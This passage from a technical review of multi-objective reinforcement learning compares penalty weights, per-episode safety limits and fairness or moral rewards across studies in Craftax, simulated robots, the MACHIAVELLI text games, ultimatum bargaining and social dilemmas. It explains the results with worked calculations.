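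The figure of 13.8 per cent exaggerates the weakness of the weighted sum. That agent earned a point more than the others and killed nearly twice as often on average, so some of its bad episodes reflect a more permissive setting. Singh and colleagues say the mismatch in return favours the weighted sum, but a higher return on this frontier comes with more kills, which makes the agent's worst episodes look worse. Another weighted-sum agent, which earned only 32.9, is a fairer comparison. It still averaged 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes, compared with 1.04 for the agent with the per-episode limit. The weighted sum therefore seems to produce worse bad episodes, but by a much smaller margin.

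The agent with the per-episode limit can also see its running totals of reward and violations, but this extra information does not explain its result. When the researchers showed the same totals to agents trained on a weighted sum, one earned 32.5 and averaged 1.12 kills in its worst tenth of episodes, close to the 1.18 of the ordinary weighted-sum agent. Under a weighted sum, the penalty for a second kill is the same as for the first, so knowing about the first gives the agent no reason to avoid a second.

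Raising the per-episode limit from one kill to two and then four increased the average number of kills in the worst tenth of episodes to 1.50 and 2.10, but the return fell from 34.2 to 34.0 and 33.2. Singh and colleagues infer that most of the temptation comes from the first kill. Imperfect training or chance must also have contributed to the lower returns, because an agent allowed four kills could always copy one allowed a single kill. Their training method is exact only without discounting, and they estimate that discounting reduced the return by about 3 points under this rule.

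### Weaker tests of the other rules

Under the sustainability rule, the gap between the methods was larger. At a return of about 34.5, the agent with a per-episode limit of one violation committed more than one in 10 per cent of episodes, compared with 55 per cent for the constrained agent. But one training run collapsed, and the agent with the limit had little reason to commit even the one violation it was allowed, because an extra unit of wood was worth about 1.1 points and the training objective subtracted 1 point for each violation within the limit.

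The proportional-force rule did not test the methods, because even an agent with no penalty killed from a distance only about 14 times in a million steps. But it exposed a problem with learning the objective from examples. In a variant of the per-episode method, a small network learned the utility from pairs of episodes that the researchers had ranked with their own rule. None of the proportional-force examples contained more than one violation, and at high returns the network rated three violations as better than one. Agents trained on its scores lost about 1.5 points of return without becoming safer.

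The rule also depends on distance instead of danger. It forbids killing an archer that is shooting from six tiles away, but an agent could comply by walking up to a harmless target before attacking it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies such gaming of norms as "norm avoidance".

### Safety budgets in simulated robots

The Craftax results may not carry over to other environments because all three rules belong to one game, but an older experiment in robot control found a similar pattern. *Saute RL* (2022) proposed a method that adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, and tested it on tasks including Car Goal, in which a simulated car must reach a target safely. The figures come from training episodes.

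| Method | Task score | Mean safety cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 68 |
| Constraint on the average, with a refined Lagrange multiplier | 2.91 | 13.7 | 83 |
| Budget for each episode | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 |

The constraint on the average made the car safer overall but made its worst episodes more dangerous, which the mean alone would not show.

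But a budget for each episode can be hard to tune. In the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), the same budget method was the most sensitive to its settings of those tested. With its budget discount set to 0.95, the agent exceeded the limit, with costs of 84 to 102. At 0.999 it stayed within the limit but earned almost no reward, or a negative one. Constraints on average cost were steadier. When the experimenters varied how much one such agent explored, its cost stayed within about one unit of the limit of 25, although its reward changed. Singh and colleagues did not test the budget method in Craftax and list it as future work.

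### The MACHIAVELLI games

In 2023, Pan and colleagues measured the conflict between reward and ethics with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures containing more than 572,000 scenes. The player reads a scene and chooses from a list of actions. Labels record whether each action involves, for example, deception, theft or killing, and how it affects the player's power and other characters' welfare. Researchers can therefore count both points and violations in the same playthrough.

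One of the 2023 agents had an "artificial conscience", a language model that predicted whether an action would be harmful. If the prediction passed a threshold, the program subtracted a penalty from the action's Q-value during training. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, retrained this agent on ten of the games and compared it with a method that needs no retraining. Their method starts with an agent trained only for points and mixes its action probabilities with those of a classifier that steers away from one kind of violation:

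(1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

The coefficient α changes how the agent acts but not what it has learned, so it is not a reward weight. The table gives points as a percentage of the maximum and scales violations so that a random player has 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
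| Mixed, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Mixed, α = 0.4 | 16.7 | 102 |
| Mixed, α = 0.6 | 14.9 | 99 |
| Mixed, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 |

The artificial conscience removed most of the excess in violations over random play and lowered the score by 2 percentage points. Mixing at α = 0.2 brought violations to the same level but lowered the score by more than 10 points. Raising α further had only gradual effects. The large initial effect probably comes from accumulating errors. At α = 0.2, the chance that five choices in a row come from the trained agent is 0.8⁵, or about a third, and a single departure may ruin a plan that took many steps to set up. An agent trained with a penalty can instead learn another route to the points.

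Part of the improvement from mixing comes from play becoming more random, since random play has fewer violations than skilled play in these games. The classifier also reduced the behaviour it targeted. At α = 1, killing fell to 50 and deception to 65 on the same scale. But less killing tended to go with more deception and spying, probably because the games offer them as alternatives. The results also varied greatly between games, so averages over ten games are imprecise.

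The 2023 study also steered a language model by prompting it to behave morally. When Mujtaba and colleagues repeated this with a small model, Llama 2 7B, violations fell from 104 to 97. The model scored about 12 per cent of the points with either prompt, no better than random play, so the test is weak evidence about steering a competent player.

The benchmark is still used to test newer models, and it is one of six tests in a risk index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. In a June 2026 rerun listed in Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92 for violations and 134 for achievement, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 95 and 86. Random play scores 100 on both measures. Each model played each game only once and saw only the current scene, with no record of earlier ones, according to *porting machiavelli to inspect*. The low achievement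 scores may therefore reflect missing information as much as limited ability. Nobody varied a weight in these tests, and they predate Anthropic's Fable models.

### Jumps and gradual changes

As the weight on a penalty rises, the penalised behaviour can decline gradually or stop abruptly. Under the no-killing rule, the share of episodes with a kill fell from 95 per cent with no penalty to 76 per cent at w = 0.1. It was about 1 per cent with the fixed penalty that never ended the episode, which is the same objective as a weighted sum with w = 1. Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill was worth about 2.5 points. If every kill had been worth that much, the agent would have ignored the penalty up to w = 0.25 and then stopped killing altogether. Kills probably differ in value, so a small penalty deters the least useful ones first, and the many separate thresholds together look like a smooth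 curve.

A flying robot showed a much sharper change in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It had to hook an object while avoiding abrupt changes in its control signals. With an ordinary penalty for abruptness, it succeeded at a weight of 0.02 but failed at 0.2 and 2, where its actions hardly changed between steps. Because the weights were ten times apart, the experiment does not show whether performance dropped suddenly at some weight or fell steeply over a range. When the penalty had a threshold, the robot succeeded at all three weights. Smoothness is not an ethical value, but the same failure could affect any rule that an agent can satisfy by doing nothing.

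Usable weights also differ between environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight safety multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest that kept at least 75 per cent of the return earned without a penalty. In a car-driving task, even the smallest, 0.3, kept less than that. Usable weights also depend on the size of the penalty, as the theory of rescaling predicts. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found that after the penalty for entering unsafe states was reduced, a larger coefficient was needed to get similar behaviour.

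The weight an agent needs can depend on where it starts, even within one environment. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* applied the ethical embedding algorithm to an agent that delivers a package near a river, where it can rescue people who fall in and must not push anyone off a bridge. A ratio weight of 0.53 was enough when the agent always started in the same place, but the required weight rose to 3.56 when it could start anywhere, because in one state the agent was about to deliver the package and had to turn back for a rescue.

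An agent trained at 3.45, slightly below that bound, still delivered the package in all 1,000 test episodes, pushed nobody, and rescued someone in each of the 874 episodes in which a person fell in. It had learned where a person would fall and waited there before making its delivery. A second agent, which followed explicit moral rules, also rescued someone whenever a person fell in, but this happened in only 631 episodes because it often finished its delivery first. Counting rescues therefore makes the agent that waited for accidents look better, and its reward included nothing for preventing them.

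## Simulated bargaining: a fairness weight in the ultimatum game

Zhang and colleagues studied two agents that learn to bargain with each other, each adapting to the other. A single-agent game like Craftax does not adapt to the agent in this way. Both agents value an equal division of the money as well as their own share, and the researchers varied the weight on equality from 0 to 1. As the weight rose, proposers made more fair offers. Responders first became stricter, then more willing to accept low offers, and then strict again.

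### Two tables for each player

One agent is always the proposer and the other is always the responder. In each round, they divide a sum of 1. The proposer chooses an offer of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chooses an acceptance threshold from the same three values. They choose simultaneously, so the responder sets its threshold before it knows the offer. Each agent's state is the pair of choices from the previous round, which gives nine possible states.

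Both players receive a fairness bonus r whenever their payoffs are equal.

| Offer | Threshold | Payoffs of proposer and responder | Bonus to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 or 0.8 | 0, 0 | r |
| 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | r |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0, 0 | r |
| 0.8 | Any | 0.2, 0.8 | 0 |

Every refusal earns the bonus, because it leaves both players with nothing.

Each player keeps one Q-table for payoff and another for the bonus, and takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the two entries. The main results are averages over 100 runs of 100 million rounds each.

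Raising the bonus r has the same effect as raising the weight ω, so the trade-off depends only on r × ω / (1 − ω), the bonus's value in units of payoff. Zhang and colleagues used r = 0.2 in their most detailed analysis. The bonus is then worth 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8 at weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 increases its value four times as much as raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5.

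### Fair play without a fairness reward

With ω = 0, the players' objective includes only money, yet about 85 per cent of offers and thresholds are 0.5. This baseline comes from *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In that study, the two players take turns as proposer and responder, with a separate Q-table for each role. Fixing the roles gave much the same result, which makes the study a reasonable baseline for the newer model.

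They traced the result to two phases of learning. In the first, the players learn to avoid failed deals. Responders stop using the threshold of 0.8, which fails most often, and proposers then have no reason to offer 0.8. After about 60,000 rounds, nearly every round ends in a deal. Pairs combine an offer of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.5, an offer of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.3, or an offer of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3.

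If the responder would accept less than a fair offer, the proposer stops making fair offers once it discovers that the responder will accept 0.3. The responder can then raise its threshold to 0.5. It earns nothing until the proposer raises its offer to match, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the wait can be worthwhile. Accepting 0.3 forever is worth 3, while refusing once and then receiving 0.5 forever is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Even four refusals in a row would leave the responder better off, at about 3.3. If the proposer raises its offer to 0.5, the pair settles on an even split; otherwise, the responder goes back to accepting 0.3.

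Once a pair has settled, random exploration rarely changes its behaviour. The 85 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects the share of pairs that become fair, rather than how often each pair plays fairly.

By the same arithmetic, a short-sighted responder should accept low offers, because even a single refusal raises its discounted payoff only if the discount factor is above 0.6. In the simulations of Zheng and colleagues, low offers and low thresholds were the only stable outcome at a discount factor of 0.1. At 0.6, with a learning rate of 0.12, fair and unfair outcomes were about equally common. This match with the calculated threshold may be partly luck, because the learning rate also matters. Players that overwrote their past experience quickly did not settle reliably on fairness at any discount factor. Almost every pair became fair when the low offer was 0.1, but only about half did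 when it was 0.45.

Fair play also occurred beyond isolated pairs. Zheng and colleagues found it more than 80 per cent of the time among 50 players arranged in a line. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study in which Q-learners on a two-dimensional grid were fairer than players that imitate others.

About 85 per cent of offers in this model are fair without a fairness weight, so adding one can raise that share by at most about 15 percentage points, though it can change much more about the responder.

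### Strict, forgiving, strict again

The table describes long-run behaviour at r = 0.2. As ω rises, the share of fair offers increases from about 85 per cent to nearly 100, but the responder's threshold does not change in the same way.

| ω | Offers | Thresholds | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Mostly 0.5, some 0.3 | Mostly 0.5, some 0.3 | Proposer earns more |
| 0.5 | Almost all 0.5 | More often 0.3 than 0.5 | Equal |
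| 0.8 | Almost all 0.5 | More often 0.5 than 0.3 | Equal |

At ω = 0.2, the value tables show why responders stay strict. After a round in which the proposer offered 0.5 and the responder would have taken 0.3, the proposer's combined value is higher for an offer of 0.3, because a bonus worth 0.05 is too small to stop it from taking an extra 0.2. A responder that lowers its threshold soon receives less, so the responder's combined values are higher for a threshold of 0.5, both after an even split and after a low offer that it accepted.

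Once ω passes about 0.3, the proposer's combined values favour an offer of 0.5 in that state too, so it offers half even to a responder that would accept less. In some states, including the one that follows an even split, its payoff table can still have a higher entry for the low offer, but the fairness table outweighs it.

At ω = 0.5, a threshold of 0.3 has a higher combined value for the responder in the two states where the pair spends most of its time. Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour "forgiving", because the responder would accept an occasional low offer from a proposer that is usually fair. At ω = 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 is again more common. Close to ω = 1, the three thresholds have nearly equal values, and responders use them about equally often.

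This is consistent with the proof that a higher weight never lowers the second value for a single agent in a fixed environment. The average fairness bonus is below 0.2 at ω = 0.2 and reaches 0.2 at the two higher weights, so the second value does not fall. The threshold reverses, but it is only one of the behaviours that produce the second value. The pattern differs from the theory of envy, in which a more envious responder always demands at least as much as a less envious one.

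### Why responders forgive low offers and then stop

A simple calculation, which Zhang and colleagues do not make, explains much of the reversal. Suppose that the proposer offers 0.3 and the responder considers only the present round. Accepting gives it a payoff of 0.3 and no bonus. Refusing gives it no payoff but earns the bonus. Accepting is better if

0.3(1 − ω) > ωr, or ω < 0.3 / (0.3 + r)

For r = 0.2, the limit is 0.6. A responder with a weight of 0.5 therefore gains more by accepting (0.15 versus 0.10), while one with a weight of 0.8 gains more by refusing (0.16 versus 0.06).

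This matters only when a low offer arrives. A proposer that has learned to offer half will offer 0.3 only when it explores, in about one round in 300. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 earn exactly the same in nearly all other rounds, so the rare low offer can determine which one does better.

At ω = 0.2, the calculation also favours accepting, by 0.24 to 0.04, but the simulated responders are strict because a low threshold leads to low offers in later rounds, which matter more than the present one. Forgiveness therefore appears only when the proposer would offer half regardless of the responder's threshold and the responder prefers a bad deal to no deal. At r = 0.2, the proposer's values change at a weight of about 0.3 in the simulation, and the responder's one-round limit is 0.6.

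The one-round view is only approximate. Applied to a proposer that faces a threshold of 0.3, it implies that a fair offer becomes better when

0.5(1 − ω) + ωr > 0.7(1 − ω), or ω > 0.2 / (0.2 + r)

For r = 0.2 this is 0.5, well above the 0.3 at which the simulated proposers changed. A low offer can lead to later refusals, which gives the proposer another reason to be fair. The responder's true limit could differ from 0.6 for similar reasons.

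Even so, the two formulas reproduce how the pattern shifts with the bonus. They predict a forgiving range between weights of 0.67 and 0.75 when r = 0.1, and between 0.29 and 0.375 when r = 0.5. In the simulations, a larger bonus also moved the changes to lower weights. When the weight is fixed and the bonus varies, the formulas predict forgiveness between r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 at ω = 0.2, but only between r = 0.05 and r = 0.075 at ω = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues found that responders at ω = 0.2 did not become strict again within the range of bonuses they tried, and that the reversal narrowed at high weights.

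Habit may also contribute. Zheng and colleagues observed that a responder with a low threshold tends to keep it while receiving fair offers, because each such round strengthens the entry for that threshold. In their payoff-only model, the proposer soon takes advantage of this. The habit can persist when a fairness weight prevents this. But habit alone would not explain why responders favour the low threshold at ω = 0.5 and the medium one at ω = 0.8.

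The responder sacrifices almost nothing by being "forgiving", because it chooses its threshold before seeing an offer and its partner almost always offers half. It would lose more if someone replaced its partner with a proposer that cared only about payoff, at least until the responder learned to be strict. Zhang and colleagues consider the reversal familiar from daily life, but they give no human data on it. Testing it would require varying how much people care about fairness and measuring the lowest offers they accept.

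### When mutual loss counts as fair

The return to strictness depends on the equality bonus being the same when both players get nothing as when each gets half. If the responder refuses an offer of 0.3, the responder gives up 0.3 and the proposer loses 0.7, but both receive the bonus r.

Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains that someone who cared only about equality would rather everyone were equally badly off than have some people better off than others. It argues that systems built to equalise results between groups have caused avoidable harm in this way, because they can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off.

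In the bargaining model, the extreme case occurs near ω = 1. The proposer offers half, and all three of the responder's thresholds earn the bonus. If the responder chose each threshold a third of the time, it would refuse a third of all fair offers, and average payoffs would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33 each, while the fairness score would remain perfect. A small weight on payoff is enough to prevent this loss, since accepting half earns both money and the bonus. At ω = 0.8, the simulated responders had almost entirely stopped choosing a threshold of 0.8.

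But at that weight the game still has an equilibrium in which both players get nothing. Suppose r = 0.2, the proposer offers 0.3 and the responder demands 0.8. There is no deal, and each scores 0.16 from the bonus. The proposer could get a deal only by offering 0.8, which would score 0.04, and the responder could get one only by accepting 0.3, which would score 0.06. Neither gains by changing alone, although an even split would give each of them 0.26. The simulated pairs did not settle into this no-deal equilibrium, perhaps because the proposer loses nothing by offering 0.5, and the responder then gains by accepting it.

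A designer could give the bonus only for completed deals. In a single round, any responder with some weight on payoff would then accept 0.3, so if the present explanation is right, high weights would no longer make responders strict. Rerunning the simulation could test this. The designer could also make the second value the payoff of the worse-off player, which is 0 after a refusal, 0.3 after an accepted low offer and 0.5 after an even split.

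With either change, the responder gains nothing from refusing, which weakens the threat that makes a selfish proposer offer more. Rewarding an outcome in which both players lose is wasteful in that round, but it can make later rounds fairer.

### A selfish proposer and a fairness-minded responder

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which only the responder's objective includes fairness. The proposer maximises payoff alone (ω = 0), and its state is only its own previous offer, so it has three states instead of nine. They justified the smaller state by pointing out that real responders see the offer, while proposers may never learn what the responder would have accepted.

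When the responder's weight and the bonus were both small, almost every offer and threshold was 0.3. As either grew, offers and thresholds rose until nearly all were 0.5, an even split. The responder's fairness reward was enough to make a selfish proposer behave fairly, much as an envious responder does in theory. If the weight exceeds 0.3 / (0.3 + r), the responder prefers to refuse a low offer even when it ignores future rewards. A proposer that keeps offering 0.3 then earns nothing, but it can earn 0.5 by offering half.

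The weights do not explain the whole difference between the two versions. At ω = 0, neither version gives fairness any weight, yet about 85 per cent of offers are fair in the original and almost none are in the revised one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the change in information suppresses fairness completely.

A likely reason is that the proposer can no longer tell a refused low offer from an accepted one when it looks up its next move. In the payoff-only model of Zheng and colleagues, the proposer can tell them apart. When a responder with a threshold of 0.5 refused an offer of 0.3 in that model, the next round was an even split more than 70 per cent of the time. When a responder with a threshold of 0.8 refused, the pair usually moved to a low offer and a low threshold instead. A proposer that sees only its own last offer cannot learn to act differently after a refusal. It still loses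 payoff when the responder refuses, but each loss changes its table only a little, and the responder may start accepting low offers before the proposer changes its offer.

The possible comparisons isolate different things.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Original version at two values of ω | The weights of both players |
| Revised version at two values of ω | The responder's weight alone |
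| Original and revised versions at ω = 0 | What the proposer can see |
| Original and revised versions at the same positive ω | The proposer's weight and what it can see |

The revised version gives the clearest evidence about one agent's weight, because the responder's ω varies while the proposer's goal and information stay fixed. Changing ω can move the pair from almost entirely unfair to almost entirely fair play. In the original version, the weight has a smaller effect on offers because learning with full information has already made most of them fair. Running a payoff-only proposer that sees all nine states against a fairness-minded responder would separate the effect of the proposer's weight from that of its information.

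### When each table expects its own best action

Both versions update each table as if the next action will be the best one for that table's objective. When the tables favour different actions, their weighted sum overestimates what the player can obtain.

An agent that relies on such a promise may wait forever. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. With one set of numbers, "left" ends the task with a payoff of 1, "right" ends it with a fairness reward of 1, and "wait" earns nothing and leaves the agent in the same state. The table shows what the agent learns with a discount factor of 0.9 and ω = 0.5.

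| Action | Payoff table | Fairness table | Weighted sum | Most the agent can really get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.9** | 0.45 |

Waiting has a value of 0.9 in both tables, but the payoff value is based on the agent going left next and the fairness value on it going right, and it cannot do both. Waiting returns the agent to the same state with the same values, so it waits forever and earns nothing. If it explores 1 per cent of the time, a random choice will end the task after 150 steps on average, but the learned policy is still to wait.

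More training does not help, because each table is already correct for an agent that pursues only that table's objective. Breaking ties at random does not help either, because waiting has strictly the highest score. A modest change of weight also fails. Left scores 1 − ω, right scores ω, and waiting scores 0.9 at every weight, so the agent waits whenever ω is between 0.1 and 0.9. The fault lies in the update, but a researcher who tried weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would see the agent wait each time and might blame the conflict between the objectives.

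Laroche and colleagues call states like this attractors, and found them in a maze game where the player collects fruit and avoids two ghosts. They gave each possible fruit position its own value estimates and added these up to choose a move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because distant rewards no longer made waiting look attractive. But a low discount factor also makes an agent short-sighted, and when they added noise to the rewards, the player could no longer detect distant fruit.

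The better remedy is to make both tables assume the same next action. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied an agent made of several learners, each with its own reward, and a central chooser that takes the action with the highest total value. They showed that the agent learns the best overall policy if each learner uses Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates with the action the agent takes next. If each uses ordinary Q-learning, the agent can learn a worse policy, because each learner values the future as if it alone will choose the actions. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with naming this error the "illusion of control".

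A version of the correction for Q-learning first finds the action a* with the highest weighted sum in the next state s′, and then updates both tables with it:

Q_P(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_P(s, a) + α [payoff + γ Q_P(s′, a*)]

Q_F(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_F(s, a) + α [bonus + γ Q_F(s′, a*)]

Multiplying the first line by 1 − ω and the second by ω and adding the results gives the ordinary Q-learning update for a single table trained on the weighted reward. Laroche and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that the corrected method reaches the best overall policy if every learner sees the full state. In the example, if the agent would go left next, waiting is worth 0.9 in payoff and 0 in fairness. The weighted sum for waiting is 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 for going left at once, so the agent does not wait.

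This correction already appears in one of the sources Zhang and colleagues cite for their approach. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé give an algorithm that updates every objective with the action that has the best combined score. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) also gives a general algorithm that uses one action to update all the objectives.

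The corrected rule is safe for a weighted sum but can still fail with a non-linear utility. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues consider a utility equal to twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One route leads to a choice between returns of (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), which both have a utility of 9. If the agent picks between them at random, its earlier estimates converge to their average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so it prefers another route with a utility of 7. This cannot happen with a weighted sum, because the average of two equally good outcomes is as good as either.

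It is unknown whether the flaw affected the bargaining results. It cannot arise at ω = 0 or ω = 1, where only one table influences the player's choices, and it cannot affect the payoff-only proposer in the revised version. However, all three weights that Zhang and colleagues examined closely lie between those extremes. After an even split, the proposer's payoff table can favour a low offer while its fairness table favours half, and this kind of disagreement inflates the weighted sum. But inflated values change behaviour only if they change how the actions rank, and there is little disagreement between the responder's tables when a pair always splits the money evenly. The one-round calculation also produces a forgiving range without using value tables. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so a researcher could find out whether the flaw mattered by replacing the update and rerunning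 the simulation.

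## Simulated social dilemmas: moral rewards, reputation and concern for others

Both players in a social dilemma face the same choice, unlike the proposer and responder in the bargaining game, so researchers can pair agents with different values and compare what each one earns. Equilibrium theory predicts that a selfish agent will exploit a partner that cares about others unconditionally. This happens in most simulations of such pairs, but learning also produces outcomes that the theory does not predict, including selfish agents that pass up easy gains.

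### Moral rewards in repeated games

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) is the first systematic study of agents with different moral rewards learning against each other. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the volunteer's dilemma (also called chicken), in which both players do worst if neither cooperates. The table gives a player's own payoffs, which differ slightly from those in the earlier examples.

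| Own move | Other's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each pair played 10,000 rounds using Q-learning, with both players' previous moves as the state. The agents began by moving at random, and their exploration rate fell steadily to zero. The researchers ran every pairing 100 times and recorded the moves in the last round.

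| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff plus the other's payoff |
| Norm-following | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the two payoffs divided by their sum |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | Half equality and half kindness, with kindness scaled down to a maximum of 1 |

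The utilitarian is the only moral agent whose reward includes its own payoff. Its reward is equivalent to putting a weight of 0.5 on the other player's payoff. The other moral agents ignore payoff altogether (ω = 1). The study therefore compares different second values rather than different weights on the same value. With these payoffs, an agent that puts a weight above one-third on the other player's payoff should always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so the utilitarian should too.

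In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian, norm-following, kindness and mixed agents all learned to cooperate with every partner. The table calls them cooperative types.

| Pair | What they learned | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | Both defect | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Selfish and any cooperative type | Only the selfish agent defects | 4, 1 | 5 |
| Selfish and equality | Both defect | 2, 2 | 4 |
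| Any two cooperative types | Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 |

The selfish agent earns twice as much with a cooperative partner as with another selfish agent. The cooperative partner earns 1, when it would have earned 2 by defecting. The pair earns 5 in total, compared with 4 for two selfish agents. This outcome, which the theory describes as an exploited altruist, appeared in all 100 runs.

The equality agent avoided exploitation by defecting against the selfish agent, as inequity aversion would predict. But because mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs. In runs of 10,000 rounds, the equality agent also exploited cooperative partners 15 to 20 per cent of the time, although this made the payoffs unequal, and it produced less equality than the cooperative types did. Tennant and colleagues traced the exploitation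 to slow learning. After 50,000 rounds, the equality agent cooperated with such partners every time.

The norm-following agent earns 0 against a defector whether it cooperates or defects. It defected in half the runs against a fixed program that always defected, but cooperated in every run against a selfish learner. The reward formula cannot explain this difference, because the agent is indifferent between the two moves against either opponent. When a reward leaves an agent indifferent, details such as its early experience and how it breaks ties can decide whether others exploit it.

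### How much equality it takes to avoid exploitation

The researchers varied a weight only for the mixed agent. When equality and kindness counted equally, this agent behaved like the kindness agent and let the selfish agent exploit it. It protected itself only when equality's share of the reward was above 0.8, and it then behaved like a pure equality agent.

A one-round calculation puts the change much lower. Suppose that the partner always defects in the prisoner's dilemma and equality has a share e. Defecting gives equal payoffs and a reward of e. Cooperating gives payoffs of 1 and 4, so the equality score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and kindness adds 1 − e. Defecting is better if

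e > 0.4e + (1 − e), or e > 0.625

The partner's early behaviour may account for the gap between 0.625 and 0.8. While the partner is still moving at random, cooperating and defecting have the same average equality score, 0.7, so only kindness distinguishes them, and it favours cooperation at any share. By the time the partner has settled on defection, the mixed agent has learned to cooperate and is exploring less and less.

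### Selfish agents that miss an easy gain

In the volunteer's dilemma, a selfish agent whose partner always cooperates should defect, which earns it 5 per round instead of 4, but it did so in only 56 or 57 per cent of runs. In the stag hunt, it should cooperate with such a partner, again to earn 5 instead of 4, but it defected in up to 43 per cent of runs. Defecting there lowered its own payoff by 1 per round and its partner's by 4.

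When the partner was a program that always cooperated, the selfish agent found the better move in both games. The mistakes therefore seem to come from the partner learning at the same time. Against a partner that moves at random, cooperating and defecting both earn 3 on average in these two games, so early experience favours neither move. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against such a partner earns 3 on average and cooperating only 2, the selfish agents always learned to defect.

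Early experience mattered even more when agents explored little from the start. With a constant exploration rate of 5 per cent, two selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection in only about a third of runs. In the remaining runs one agent exploited the other, and each was exploited about equally often. Both agents had the same selfish reward, but an observer could easily mistake the one that cooperated and lost for an altruist.

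The theory also predicts that one committed stag hunter is enough to get a selfish partner to hunt stag. In these runs, the committed hunter succeeded only slightly more than half the time. Two selfish agents did worse, with both defecting in 36 per cent of runs.

### Populations that choose their partners

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) moved from pairs of agents to populations of 16. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent looked at the others' latest moves, picked a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got nothing. Each agent used one neural network to choose partners and another to choose moves.

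The researchers kept the selfish agent and the four unmixed moral types, and added an antisocial opposite for each moral type. For example, one minimises the total payoff and another earns a reward for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types, which gave nine populations.

Cooperation was highest, at about 70 per cent, when utilitarian or kindness agents were the majority. With a norm-following majority it was about 60 per cent, even though the norm-followers almost always cooperated. They had learned to choose antisocial partners, which then exploited them.

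The norm-followers' reward explains this choice. They received a penalty of 5 only for defecting against an agent that had cooperated last time. Since 5 per cent of moves were random, an agent that had learned to cooperate still defected by accident 2.5 per cent of the time. It therefore lost an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per round in penalties if it chose a cooperative partner, and nothing if it chose a defector. The reward did not include payoff, so it was no lower when the agent got 0 from a defector instead of 3 from a cooperator.

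The norm-followers earned the lowest payoffs of any type, though they did well by their own reward. Antisocial agents gained the most from them, especially where norm-followers were the majority, and this exploitation kept the group's total payoff below that of a group with a utilitarian majority. A small weight on payoff would probably have changed the norm-followers' choice of partner, since 3 points of payoff outweigh an expected penalty of 0.125 at any ω below about 0.96.

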